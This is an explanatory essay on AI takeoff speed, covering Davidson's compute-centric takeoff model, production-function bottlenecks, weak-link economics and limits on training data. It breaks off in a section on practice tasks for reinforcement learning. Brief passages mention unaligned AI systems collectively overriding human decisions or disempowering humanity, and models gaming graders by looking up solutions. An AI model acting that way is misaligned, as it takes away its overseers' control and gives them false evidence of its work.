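# Non-compute bottlenecks between early AI arrival and fast takeoff

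## How the compute needed for full automation sets both arrival and takeoff speed

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually name a date, such as the year when machines will be able to do everything an office worker does. Researchers use a separate term, takeoff speed, for how fast the change happens once it has begun. For example, after machines become able to do a fifth of the world's mental work, they might take thirty more years to manage the rest, or only two. A short takeoff gives governments, firms and workers little time between the first large effects and the last ones.

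Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model, one of the more detailed models of takeoff speed, while working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats AI progress as mainly the result of using more computation and using it better. Davidson started from Biological Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford that much. Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve at a steady rate, but Davidson let AI speed up the research once it could do part of it, so he could ask how long the last stretch before full automation would take. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a public website where visitors can enter their own numbers, according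 to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

It finds that the less compute full automation needs, the sooner that automation arrives and the faster the final stretch towards it. Slower processes, such as gathering data, running experiments, building factories, writing rules and reorganising firms, might break this link between early arrival and fast takeoff. Whether they can depends on what causes the link.

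### What the model counts

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI system. Forecasters count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication, say) and write the totals in powers of ten, so that 1e36 means a 1 followed by 36 zeros. Algorithms differ in how much they get out of an operation. Davidson therefore works with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If one operation in 2025 does the work of ten in 2020, it counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world at a given moment:

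effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's median estimate was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, though he treated the figure as highly uncertain. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on how these forecasts have fared, so the median equals ten trillion GPT-3 training runs. In defining the requirement this way, Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 ideas, given two to five years of experiments, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. Anyone who thinks human-level AI requires an insight that no amount of compute can replace would reject this assumption.

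A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely, or that the brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include taking in what the leak looks and sounds like, choosing a repair, and deciding second by second what to do. The model's percentages leave out the plumber's physical labour. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the share of people's total 2020 earnings that came from doing it.

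With those weights, Davidson defined two milestones. 20%-AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and 100%-AI could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means roughly "at a profit and within a year", and the milestones depend heavily on this definition. To automate a task, AI must be able to do it, and there must be enough chips to run a copy for every person now doing it. In the simulations, a shortage of chips for this was rarely the obstacle. Davidson admitted that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% the world might already look transformed. World output was about $100 trillion a year and half of it went to labour, so 20% of the work was worth about $10 trillion a year. His main measure of takeoff is the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI.

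In the model, the two milestones differ in how much effective compute they require. Davidson's best guess was that 100%-AI requires 10,000 times as much as 20%-AI, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude is a compromise among arguments that don't agree very well, and nobody has measured the gap. The longer summary on Open Philanthropy's site gives the arguments. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of its predecessor's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size in effect might carry AI from 20% to 100% automation, which gives about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives only two. A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, which he extrapolated ("heroically", in his word) to 120 points for a brain ten times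 larger, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute. The gap could also exceed five orders, because the last tasks may require AI to train on projects that run for months rather than seconds.

### From a gap to a number of years

Takeoff time is then the distance to cover in effective compute divided by the speed of covering it. Effective compute is the product of three factors, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

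Davidson first estimated how quickly the largest training run would grow with human investment alone. It would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at the start, then by about 0.4 once developers could no longer raise their share of the world's AI chips. At the average rate of about 0.5, growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A fuller simulation of the same case, which included more of the obstacles to turning money into research, gave twelve years. When he then let AI do part of the research on chips and algorithms, in proportion to the tasks it could perform, the time fell from twelve years to five.

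Simple algebra shows why the help is that large. Let the fraction of the gap still to cross be x, which falls from 1 to 0. Without AI's help the speed is 1, so the last 0.8 of the gap (everything after the first 20%) takes 0.8 units of time. With help the speed is 1/x, so it is twice the original when half the gap remains and ten times the original when a tenth remains. Crossing the last fraction f then takes f²/2 units of time, or 0.32 for the last 0.8. This is 2.5 times faster than without help, and the full simulation also shortens takeoff by about 2.5 times. Most of the saving comes near the end, when AI does nearly all the research.

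Davidson didn't trust any single set of inputs, so he and Epoch ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random from ranges he thought reasonable. The median takeoff was about three years, shorter than the five years in his best-guess case, partly because some draws had a low training requirement, which rules out a wide gap.

### Why a low requirement also shortens takeoff

The effect on arrival needs little explanation. If full automation takes less effective compute, developers get to that amount sooner.

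One effect of a low compute requirement for full automation is to limit the gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, because 20%-AI has to lie between the systems of the day and 100%-AI. Davidson judged in 2023 that even a 300-fold scale-up of the best existing systems, to about 1e27 effective FLOP, wouldn't produce 20%-AI. If 100%-AI requires 1e36, the gap then has to be smaller than nine orders of magnitude, which rules out very little. If it requires 1e31, the limit falls to four orders of magnitude, which is Davidson's best guess for the gap itself.

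A low requirement also lets developers cross the gap faster. The quickest way to enlarge a training run is to give it more of the chips that already exist. Davidson guessed that the share of existing chips used in a training run could triple every year once investors recognized AI's value, and that in 2023 it could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He expected that by 2030 it could grow only by a factor of 10 to 100. If 20%-AI arrives early, developers can cover much of the remaining gap by buying or borrowing chips from other uses. If it arrives late, they will have used up that reserve and will have to wait for new chip factories, better chip designs and better algorithms. A gap of only two orders of magnitude would take two or three years to cross through human investment alone.

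However, Davidson noted that if the requirement is below about 1e28, the world might have too few chips to run enough AI researchers to speed things up much. Still, when he varied the model's inputs one at a time, the training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the gap.

Together, the two parts of the argument show that compute won't delay the final stage of automation if the compute requirement is low, but something else still could. For example, a data shortage that affects only the harder tasks would lengthen takeoff without changing the compute requirement.

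### The 2023 forecasts

Davidson published both the output of his simulations and his own probabilities, which he adjusted for what the model left out. His probabilities come from his January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He gave both sets of numbers for his median estimate of the compute needed for full automation and for a much lower requirement.

| | Median requirement 1e36 FLOP | Median requirement 1e31 FLOP |
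|---|---|---|
| Simulations: median date of 100%-AI | 2043 | about 2034 |
| Simulations: median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Simulations: takeoff, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
| Davidson's probability of takeoff under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Davidson's probability of takeoff under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Davidson's probability of takeoff under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

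The takeoff figures assume that 100%-AI arrives by 2100. Davidson called his probabilities "not robust", and the medians changed slightly between versions. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical account of the equations, gives a median arrival year of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. These changes are small compared with the spread within each column. Cutting the compute requirement by a factor of 100,000 shortened the median takeoff by only about a year, but it affected slow takeoffs more, halving the 90th percentile. The safest reading is that a low requirement makes a drawn-out takeoff unlikely in a model where only compute and research effort can prolong it.

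The correlation reverses when the requirement stays fixed. If 100%-AI always takes 1e36 FLOP, a faster takeoff means a narrower gap between the requirements for 20%-AI and 100%-AI, so 20%-AI comes later, AI has less time to help with the research, and 100%-AI comes later too. In Davidson's model, a takeoff two years shorter goes with an arrival about three years later. This is compatible with the table, which compares worlds with different requirements for 100%-AI, whereas this comparison fixes that requirement and moves the 20%-AI requirement closer to it. It also assumes that nothing else changes, which may be wrong. If the obstacle that slows takeoff also makes AI less useful to AI researchers, takeoff gets longer and arrival gets later together.

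Astral Codex Ten reports that the effective compute of training runs grew about 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 times Cotra and Davidson had forecast, mainly because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year rather than the expected 1.3 times. John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with the higher growth rates and got a forecast of human-level AI in 2030.

### What AI can do and what it changes

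All the figures so far concern capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI systems can do. Impact takeoff is the growth in AI's effects on the economy or another domain, such as military power. The full report describes how impact takeoff could be slower or faster than capabilities takeoff. Regulation and safety worries might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces and ease only over decades, so that impact takeoff is slow even though capabilities takeoff is fast. Or the delays might shrink as AI improves, so that previously unused capabilities reach the economy all at once.

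Davidson thought it more likely than not that AI's impact would lag behind its capabilities. In the January post he guessed that it would take about three years to go from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, and about ten years to go from AI being deployed in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. The second guess assumes developers succeed in aligning AI (making it do what people intend). He expected a lag because new technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers and organisations facing replacement will try to block AI, and people will be slow to hand important decisions to machines even when the machines are safe.

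He held this view weakly and gave several considerations against it. A laboratory with a very capable system may prefer to use it for its own research before selling it, so deployment could start late and then be extremely quick. Superhuman AI might find honest ways around the obstacles, such as persuading regulators that it can cure diseases. Without alignment, he expected the reverse order, with AI's impact jumping when the systems collectively realised they could override human decisions. He expected hardly any lag within AI research, because the people who build the systems are also their users and regulators have less influence there.

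The ten-year figure did not come from a simulation. In the model, world output is doubling about every 0.7 years just before 100%-AI. Davidson flagged these growth rates as too high because the simulations include no delay between developing AI and using it. He also gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. That is about 6% of the value of cognitive work, and he thought AI could probably do more than 85% of that work by that point. He therefore thought it unlikely, but quite possible, that the use of AI would lag very far behind its abilities.

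### What the model leaves out

Davidson acknowledged several gaps in his model. It includes algorithms and compute as inputs to AI development, but omits data and the simulated environments in which some systems are trained. He thought this could bias the estimated takeoff speed in either direction, depending on how quickly their supply can grow, but he pointed out that the stock of high-quality data, unlike compute, wasn't already doubling every one to three years. The model also omits delays in deployment and assumes that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it move immediately to the remaining tasks, with no time spent retraining or looking for work.

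The fourth omission, mentioned in a footnote, is AI's effect on research outside chips and algorithms. AI in the model improves both and produces goods and services, but general productivity grows along a path that Davidson set in advance. This probably makes the model underestimate economic growth, since AI good enough to design chips would presumably also help with research in other fields, such as chemistry.

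To allow for the frictions, he lengthened his estimate of takeoff by about 30%. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, in case AI progress came in a jump. These adjustments nearly cancel at the median, which was three years after adjustment and 2.9 in the simulations, but they raise the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20. He made the adjustments by eye. The 30% is a reasonable enough placeholder, but that single figure covers data collection, slow adoption in AI research and the movement of workers, and no calculation supports it.

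The word "readily" excludes most of the delay in adoption before this correction is applied. In the full report, AI can readily perform a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. Suppose an AI could settle insurance claims, but only after insurers had spent five years rebuilding their records. The task won't be readily automatable until the insurers finish rebuilding or a better AI can work with the existing records. If the insurers could instead switch over in ten months but don't get round to it, the task counts as readily automatable from the first day, however long they delay.

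Delay from reorganising work thus makes 20%-AI arrive later, while delay from people's choices is left out of the measure. Davidson noticed that the first kind of delay can make takeoff faster, as the model measures it, even though it slows the spread of AI through real firms. If it is hard to fit AI into part of a job, then an AI that can slot into 20% of tasks with little fuss must already be close to one that can do whole jobs, so the measured takeoff is shorter. A takeoff of only a few years would also leave firms no time for the reorganisation that would have let them use weaker AI.

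## When a slow input breaks the link

In Davidson's model, a low training requirement brings full automation sooner and also shortens the final stretch before it. A slow input can break this link between early arrival and fast takeoff, but only if the delay comes at the right time.

Suppose an electricity shortage delays every large training run by five years. 20%-AI and 100%-AI both arrive five years late, so people get five more years to prepare, but takeoff is just as fast. If the shortage instead begins only once 20%-AI exists, perhaps because the last tasks need much larger training runs, then only 100%-AI is late, and capabilities takeoff lasts five years longer. A delay in putting finished systems to use changes neither date and lengthens only impact takeoff.

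An input binds when adding more of the other inputs no longer helps much. A bottleneck can produce early arrival with slow takeoff only if it binds after capable AI exists. If it delays the first capable systems by as much as it delays everything after them, takeoff starts later but is no slower.

It also matters whether the delay overlaps with takeoff. In an invented example, capabilities takeoff lasts one year if the training requirement is low and five years if it is high, and firms need ten years to adopt the technology. If firms start adopting only when takeoff has finished, the whole transition takes 11 years in the low-requirement world and 15 in the high-requirement world. Early AI still brings a faster transition, but the transition is only about a quarter shorter, while takeoff is 80% shorter. If firms start adopting when takeoff starts, adoption outlasts takeoff in both worlds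 and the transition takes 10 years in each. The training requirement then has no effect on how fast AI changes the economy, although it still affects how fast AI improves.

Adoption may not take ten years in both worlds, because when AI arrives early, courts, hospitals, power grids and company records have had less time to get ready for it. Suppose adoption takes 15 years in the low-requirement world and still takes ten in the other. The full transition then takes 16 years in the low-requirement world and 15 in the other if adoption follows takeoff, or 15 and 10 if the two run alongside each other, so early AI brings the slower transition in both cases. The opposite is also possible, since more capable AI might be easier to adopt.

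### How far output can rise when one input stays fixed

The example treats a delay as a block of years, but most slow inputs do something less tidy. Output keeps rising while one input stands still, only by less and less. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Davidson's model contains three of them, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. A version with two inputs is enough to show the principle:

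Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output. K is the slow input, such as machines and buildings, and C is cognitive work, which AI can supply in growing amounts. All three start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much K matters at the start, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), is 1/(1−ρ), so it is below one when ρ is below zero.

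If ρ is negative, C^ρ is one divided by a positive power of C. So if K stays at 1 while C grows without limit, C^ρ shrinks towards zero, the second term disappears, and output approaches the finite limit a^(1/ρ). For a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5 the limit is 4, so output never exceeds four times its starting level, however much thinking AI supplies. For a = 0.3 and ρ = −0.25 the limit is about 123.

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × C^(1−a), which has no ceiling. Each doubling of C raises output by the same percentage, however large C already is.

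| Cognitive work, as a multiple of the start | Output if a = 0.5, ρ = −0.5 | Output if a = 0.3, ρ = −0.25 | Output if Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 14 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 53 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 123 | No limit |

With the first set of values, a hundredfold increase in cognitive work gives most of the possible gain in output. With the second, output is still less than halfway to the ceiling after a ten-thousandfold increase, so the ceiling would hardly matter for a long time.

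Davidson's limit for the whole economy matches the first column. In his model in the *Takeoff speeds report*, GDP rises only about fourfold if cognitive labour becomes infinite while physical capital and technology stay fixed. He also assumed that capital does half of the tasks that produce GDP, and together these figures imply a ρ of −0.5. He gives the example of a house, which needs physical inputs that no amount of thinking can replace. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might therefore raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

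He assumed that research is less constrained. Capital does 30% of the tasks in his model of hardware research and none in software research. He also chose substitution values that hold GDP back much more than research, based on a thought experiment about uploading the smartest minds and running billions of them at 100 times human speed. He thought research would go much faster, but that these minds couldn't do nearly as much to supply people with goods and services using existing technology. This intuition is plausible, but it concerns an extreme case, and he didn't fit it to any data.

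To show the effect of such an assumption, the second column of the table combines the 30% share from hardware research with an illustrative ρ of −0.25. If ρ stayed at −0.5, the smaller share alone would raise the ceiling from 4 to only 11, so most of the jump to 123 comes from the easier substitution. A modest difference in ρ can therefore determine whether a fixed stock of equipment is a serious obstacle to research or a minor one.

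Davidson first modeled the economy as Cobb-Douglas, which shows how much the ceiling changes the forecast. If the effective compute for running AI grows by about 100% a year, AI adds roughly half a percentage point of growth for each percent of cognitive tasks it has automated. At 60% automation, AI alone would make the world economy grow by 30% a year. He expected that growth rate to require more automation once he included the bottlenecks.

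A ceiling limits the size of the gain much more than its speed. If the world economy quadrupled in three years on its way to a seemingly low ceiling, it would grow by almost 60% a year, compared with about 7% a year if the quadrupling took twenty years. Once output nears the ceiling, growth depends on the slow input. In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles output, so the ceiling is a^(1/ρ) × K and rises at the same rate as K. If machines and buildings grow by 3% a year, output eventually does too, unless better technology adds to its growth.

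### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a simpler version of the same limit. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine helps only with the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. If a share s of the original time can't be compressed and everything else becomes n times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1−s)/n)

and as n grows the speed-up approaches 1/s.

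An engineering project might take ten months, two of which the team spends waiting for a part. If AI does the other eight months of work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 months, which is 3.6 times faster. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes two months, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of five. This is the CES function with ρ = −1 (an elasticity of one half), where the ceiling a^(1/ρ) equals 1/a.

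The value of s in Amdahl's law can change, though people often apply the law to research as if s were fixed. The team could lower s by ordering the part before finishing the design, or by paying for faster delivery. It could also run twenty such projects at once. Each would still take two months, but the number finished per year could rise by far more than five times. The limit is strict only where each step needs the result of the previous one, as when researchers must wait for the results of a clinical trial before choosing the next drug to try.

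### Weak links and the Baumol effect

For a whole economy, the slow input is often human labour in work that machines can't yet do. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musician-hours to perform as it did when it was written, while factories need fewer hours for each product. Musicians' wages must still roughly keep up with wages elsewhere, or people would stop becoming musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and the kinds of work that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Because of it, a sector can become so productive that its share of spending shrinks and its further improvement adds little to overall growth.

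Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this idea into the economics of AI in a 2019 paper. They treated AI as the latest step in a long process of automation, divided production into tasks that complement one another, and let machines take over more tasks over time. In their model, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a moderate rate, because the few tasks left to people hold back the rest. But growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, and under certain conditions automating research alone may be enough.

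Jones and Tonetti (2026) put numbers on the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which calls the tasks "weak links". In their model, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of that one task. Firms assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever can do it more cheaply. When a firm switches a task to a machine, the two cost the same, so a gradual switch adds nothing to productivity at that moment. Productivity rises afterwards because machines get better at their tasks faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the American data. Jones and Tonetti estimated that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined) by 2023.

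They then simulated future growth. In the simulation based on the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is an artefact of the mathematics, but even in this extreme case, growth explodes only when the last weak links have gone.

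The dates deserve little confidence, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they themselves call "heroic". They also mark the paper as preliminary. Coey (2026) discussed an earlier version in March 2026, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, and quoted its projection that output would be only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

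Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that followed a talk by Jones, says the fastest scenario in the paper reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Historical data can't settle the disagreement, because the calibrations come from decades when no machine could do most cognitive work.

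Weak links also slow AI's benefits more than its harms. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could hack the financial system or a virology lab long before AI could run either. A bottleneck that holds GDP down for twenty years may therefore give no protection against misuse.

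### Why the ceiling can rise

The ceiling depends on K staying fixed, but people can build more machines. This is central to Erdil and Besiroglu's (2023) argument, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, that AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year or more. Investment can't quickly increase the number of human workers. If AI can replace them, an economy can produce both labour and capital, and use its extra output to make more of each.

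By one estimate, building an AI that does one person's work would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, if its computing needs match a common estimate for the human brain. In a simple model at that cost, an economy that invests a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year without any improvement in technology. A delay of a few years between paying for the AI workers and getting them would reduce growth only slightly. However, the result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the brain does ten times as much computation, at the high end of the range considered, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices.

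Better technology relaxes the condition further. Using existing estimates of how fast new ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling everything an economy can build raises output by at least 60%. Growth can therefore accelerate even if some inputs, such as land, stay fixed. They also thought the Earth had about a hundred times as much habitable land as people had built on, and received a thousand times as much solar energy as people used.

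They still took the objection seriously. The growth rate had risen by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the agricultural era before slower population growth held it back, and from that they derived a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before the rate rose another tenfold. That estimate is based on a single event, so it is very weak evidence. After looking at land, energy and capital, they judged it "unlikely" that such inputs would prevent explosive growth, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

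Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note* shows that once machines can do everything, economic growth depends on how fast the stock of machines grows. In its example, an economy needs two dollars of machine capital for each dollar of annual output. If people reinvest 40% of output, the economy grows by 20% a year, minus the share of machines that wears out each year. The note adds that land, energy or materials could still limit growth.

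Epoch AI built a larger model along these lines, *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI automation would affect the economy. Davidson assumed a path for investment, but GATE calculates how much is worthwhile at each point. It also includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to add compute and other capital quickly, and lets users choose how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other. Adjustment costs are a more realistic way to treat most slow inputs than a fixed K, since they slow an input's growth instead of preventing it. But the results depend on the settings users choose, and the model can't show which elasticity is right.

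The speed limit matters because takeoff may be short. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2: transition dynamics*, an analysis on LessWrong, follows the American economy sector by sector after full automation, holding consumption at its existing level. Even if all other output goes into investment, energy production can't double within the first two years, because the industries that make capital goods start as such a small part of the economy. Davidson's median takeoff lasts about three years. Over that period K is close to fixed, so the ceiling is a fair approximation, though it would be a poor one over twenty years.

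### When workers move to the remaining tasks

Capital isn't the only thing that can adjust. When AI takes over some tasks, the people who did them can work on what is left. Erdil and Besiroglu showed how much this helps. Let f be the fraction of tasks that AI can't do, and suppose AI supplies as much as anyone wants of the others. If workers spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/f times as much labour as before, and output rises by a factor of

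f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With a tenth of tasks left and ρ = −1, output rises a hundredfold. It would have risen tenfold, which is Amdahl's limit again, if the workers had stayed where they were. The other factor of ten comes from workers moving to the remaining tasks.

The same formula implies that most of the growth comes late. At ρ = −1, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by only 23%, whereas raising the automated share from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that even a steady pace of automation would produce slow growth at first and extremely fast growth towards the end. A weak link can therefore make the early part of an impact takeoff look uneventful without making the final part less abrupt. The whole transition stays slow only if there is a task that AI cannot do, either permanently or for a very long time.

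The hundredfold figure assumes that AI can supply practically unlimited work on the automated tasks and that workers can change occupations. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. They also acknowledged that nobody has good information about f. Changing occupations can be difficult too. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes this friction in an economic model of AI, noting that a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. In that model, the friction can cause lasting increases in unemployment. If retraining takes five years and takeoff takes three, the retrained workers will arrive too late to prevent most of the harm from the shortage.

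### What economists have measured

Almost everything above depends on the elasticity of substitution. Economists have estimated it many times for capital and labour, and nearly always found it below one. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a survey by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis in which Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3, as well as estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval and about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young.

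Erdil and Besiroglu use these estimates directly as a guide to how well tasks substitute for one another, and say that a ρ below about −2 is probably outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as an upper bound on substitution between tasks, because firms can hand some tasks from people to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour replace each other more easily in the data than any two tasks do. They therefore use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, or a ρ of about −2.3. Their argument for an upper bound seems right, but it doesn't show how far below the bound the true value lies.

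The choice has large effects when a tenth of tasks remain and AI supplies the rest without limit:

| Elasticity | ρ | Output multiple if workers stay put | Output multiple if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 215 | 2,150 |

Even the lowest elasticity in the table allows a 27-fold rise if workers move. Over thirty years, that would be nearly 12% growth a year, far above the 2.5% in Jones and Tonetti's cautious simulation. The simulation's slow growth therefore depends not only on a low elasticity but also on slow automation and machines that improve at roughly their historical rate. People who expect powerful AI soon reject those last two assumptions.

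Jones and Tonetti offer further evidence for complementarity. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The share fell because the price of computing dropped faster than its use grew, as an elasticity below one predicts. At an elasticity of one half, making an input that earns 3% of income infinitely plentiful would raise output by only about 3%. But this calculation assumes that computers keep doing the same tasks, and AI matters to growth mainly because it lets them do new ones.

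These studies measured how firms combined machines with human workers. None measured the elasticity between AI's cognitive work and laboratory equipment, or between AI and the people who approve its decisions. The firms also usually had years to adjust, and substitution tends to be easier over longer periods because firms can redesign a factory or hand over tasks that they couldn't change in a month. They would have little time for that in a takeoff of one to three years, so the relevant elasticity is probably lower than the published estimates, and slow inputs would hold back the economy most when AI improves fastest.

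## Training data and feedback from real work

Davidson's model leaves out data, the first of the slow inputs. Developers usually start by training a language model to predict the next token (about four-fifths of an English word), which is called pre-training. They then have it practise tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Both stages need data that somebody has to produce. The most important kinds are public text, tasks that a program can score, records of expert and company work, and recordings of robots handling objects.

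### Why compute can't stand in for text

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a given amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. The best amount of text therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute calls for ten times more text. The usual formula for the result, known as the Chinchilla law, is

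L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. If D can't grow, a bigger model shrinks only the term containing N, and the error never falls below E + B/D^β. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) calculated that enlarging the model on a fixed stock of text helps at most as much as about two orders of magnitude of extra compute.

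Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold. They simulated a future text shortage by training small models on only 200 million tokens. Repeating the text helped at first, but eventually the models overfitted, memorising examples at the expense of general patterns. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then penalised large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, this approach would perform as well as the standard method does with five times as much text.

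Compute can therefore replace some text. But if compute quadruples each year, the optimal amount of text doubles each year, so a fivefold reduction in the text needed offsets a little over two years of growth. The experiments used about 50,000 times less text than the largest training sets of 2024, although Kim and colleagues' extrapolations suggest that the reduction would persist at larger scales.

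The shortage also gets worse as models grow. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a lack of fresh text hurts larger models more, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts the same penalty at every size. Text and model size are therefore complements, like the inputs in the CES formula. Xu and colleagues also tried hiding random parts of the text during training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data, or less than five months of growth.

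### The forecast that text would run out

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 update moved the likely date to around 2028, with an 80% chance of it falling between 2026 and 2032. The update estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

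The full version of *Will we run out of data?* estimates the stock of text from Google's index, which held roughly 250 billion pages, or around 510 trillion tokens. Between 10% and 40% of web text was good enough to train on, and developers could get up to five times as much value from it by training on it repeatedly. The stock was growing by at most 10% a year, while training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year.

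The date moved because researchers had learned to use text better. They found that carefully filtered web pages train models at least as well as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated amount of good text fivefold. Training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. Developers' choice of model size also affects the date. Many train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Taken to an extreme, this practice would have used up the stock by 2025. Outsiders can't easily check how close developers are to the limit, since companies have often kept the size of their training sets secret.

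Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to get around the shortage because the problem would attract investment. Much of that investment went into practice tasks.

### Tasks that a program can score

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. The task might be to fix a bug in a software project, with the project's own tests as the grader, or to build a table in a copy of Excel. OpenAI's o1, trained this way on mathematics and coding problems, started the trend. Successful attempts can also serve as synthetic data, meaning training text written by AI. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can throw out the wrong answers.

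Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. The practice environment costs extra. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs perhaps $300,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task over its lifetime. Mechanize sells tasks, however, so it benefits if buyers think cheap ones cost more in the end.

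Barber and Denain's interviewees worried much more about quality control than about money. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, such as looking up the solution, so builders have to test each grader repeatedly. Money is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that would pay for roughly 500,000 to five million tasks, ignoring the cost of the environments themselves. By comparison, OpenAI's projected compute budget for research in 2026 was about $19 billion.

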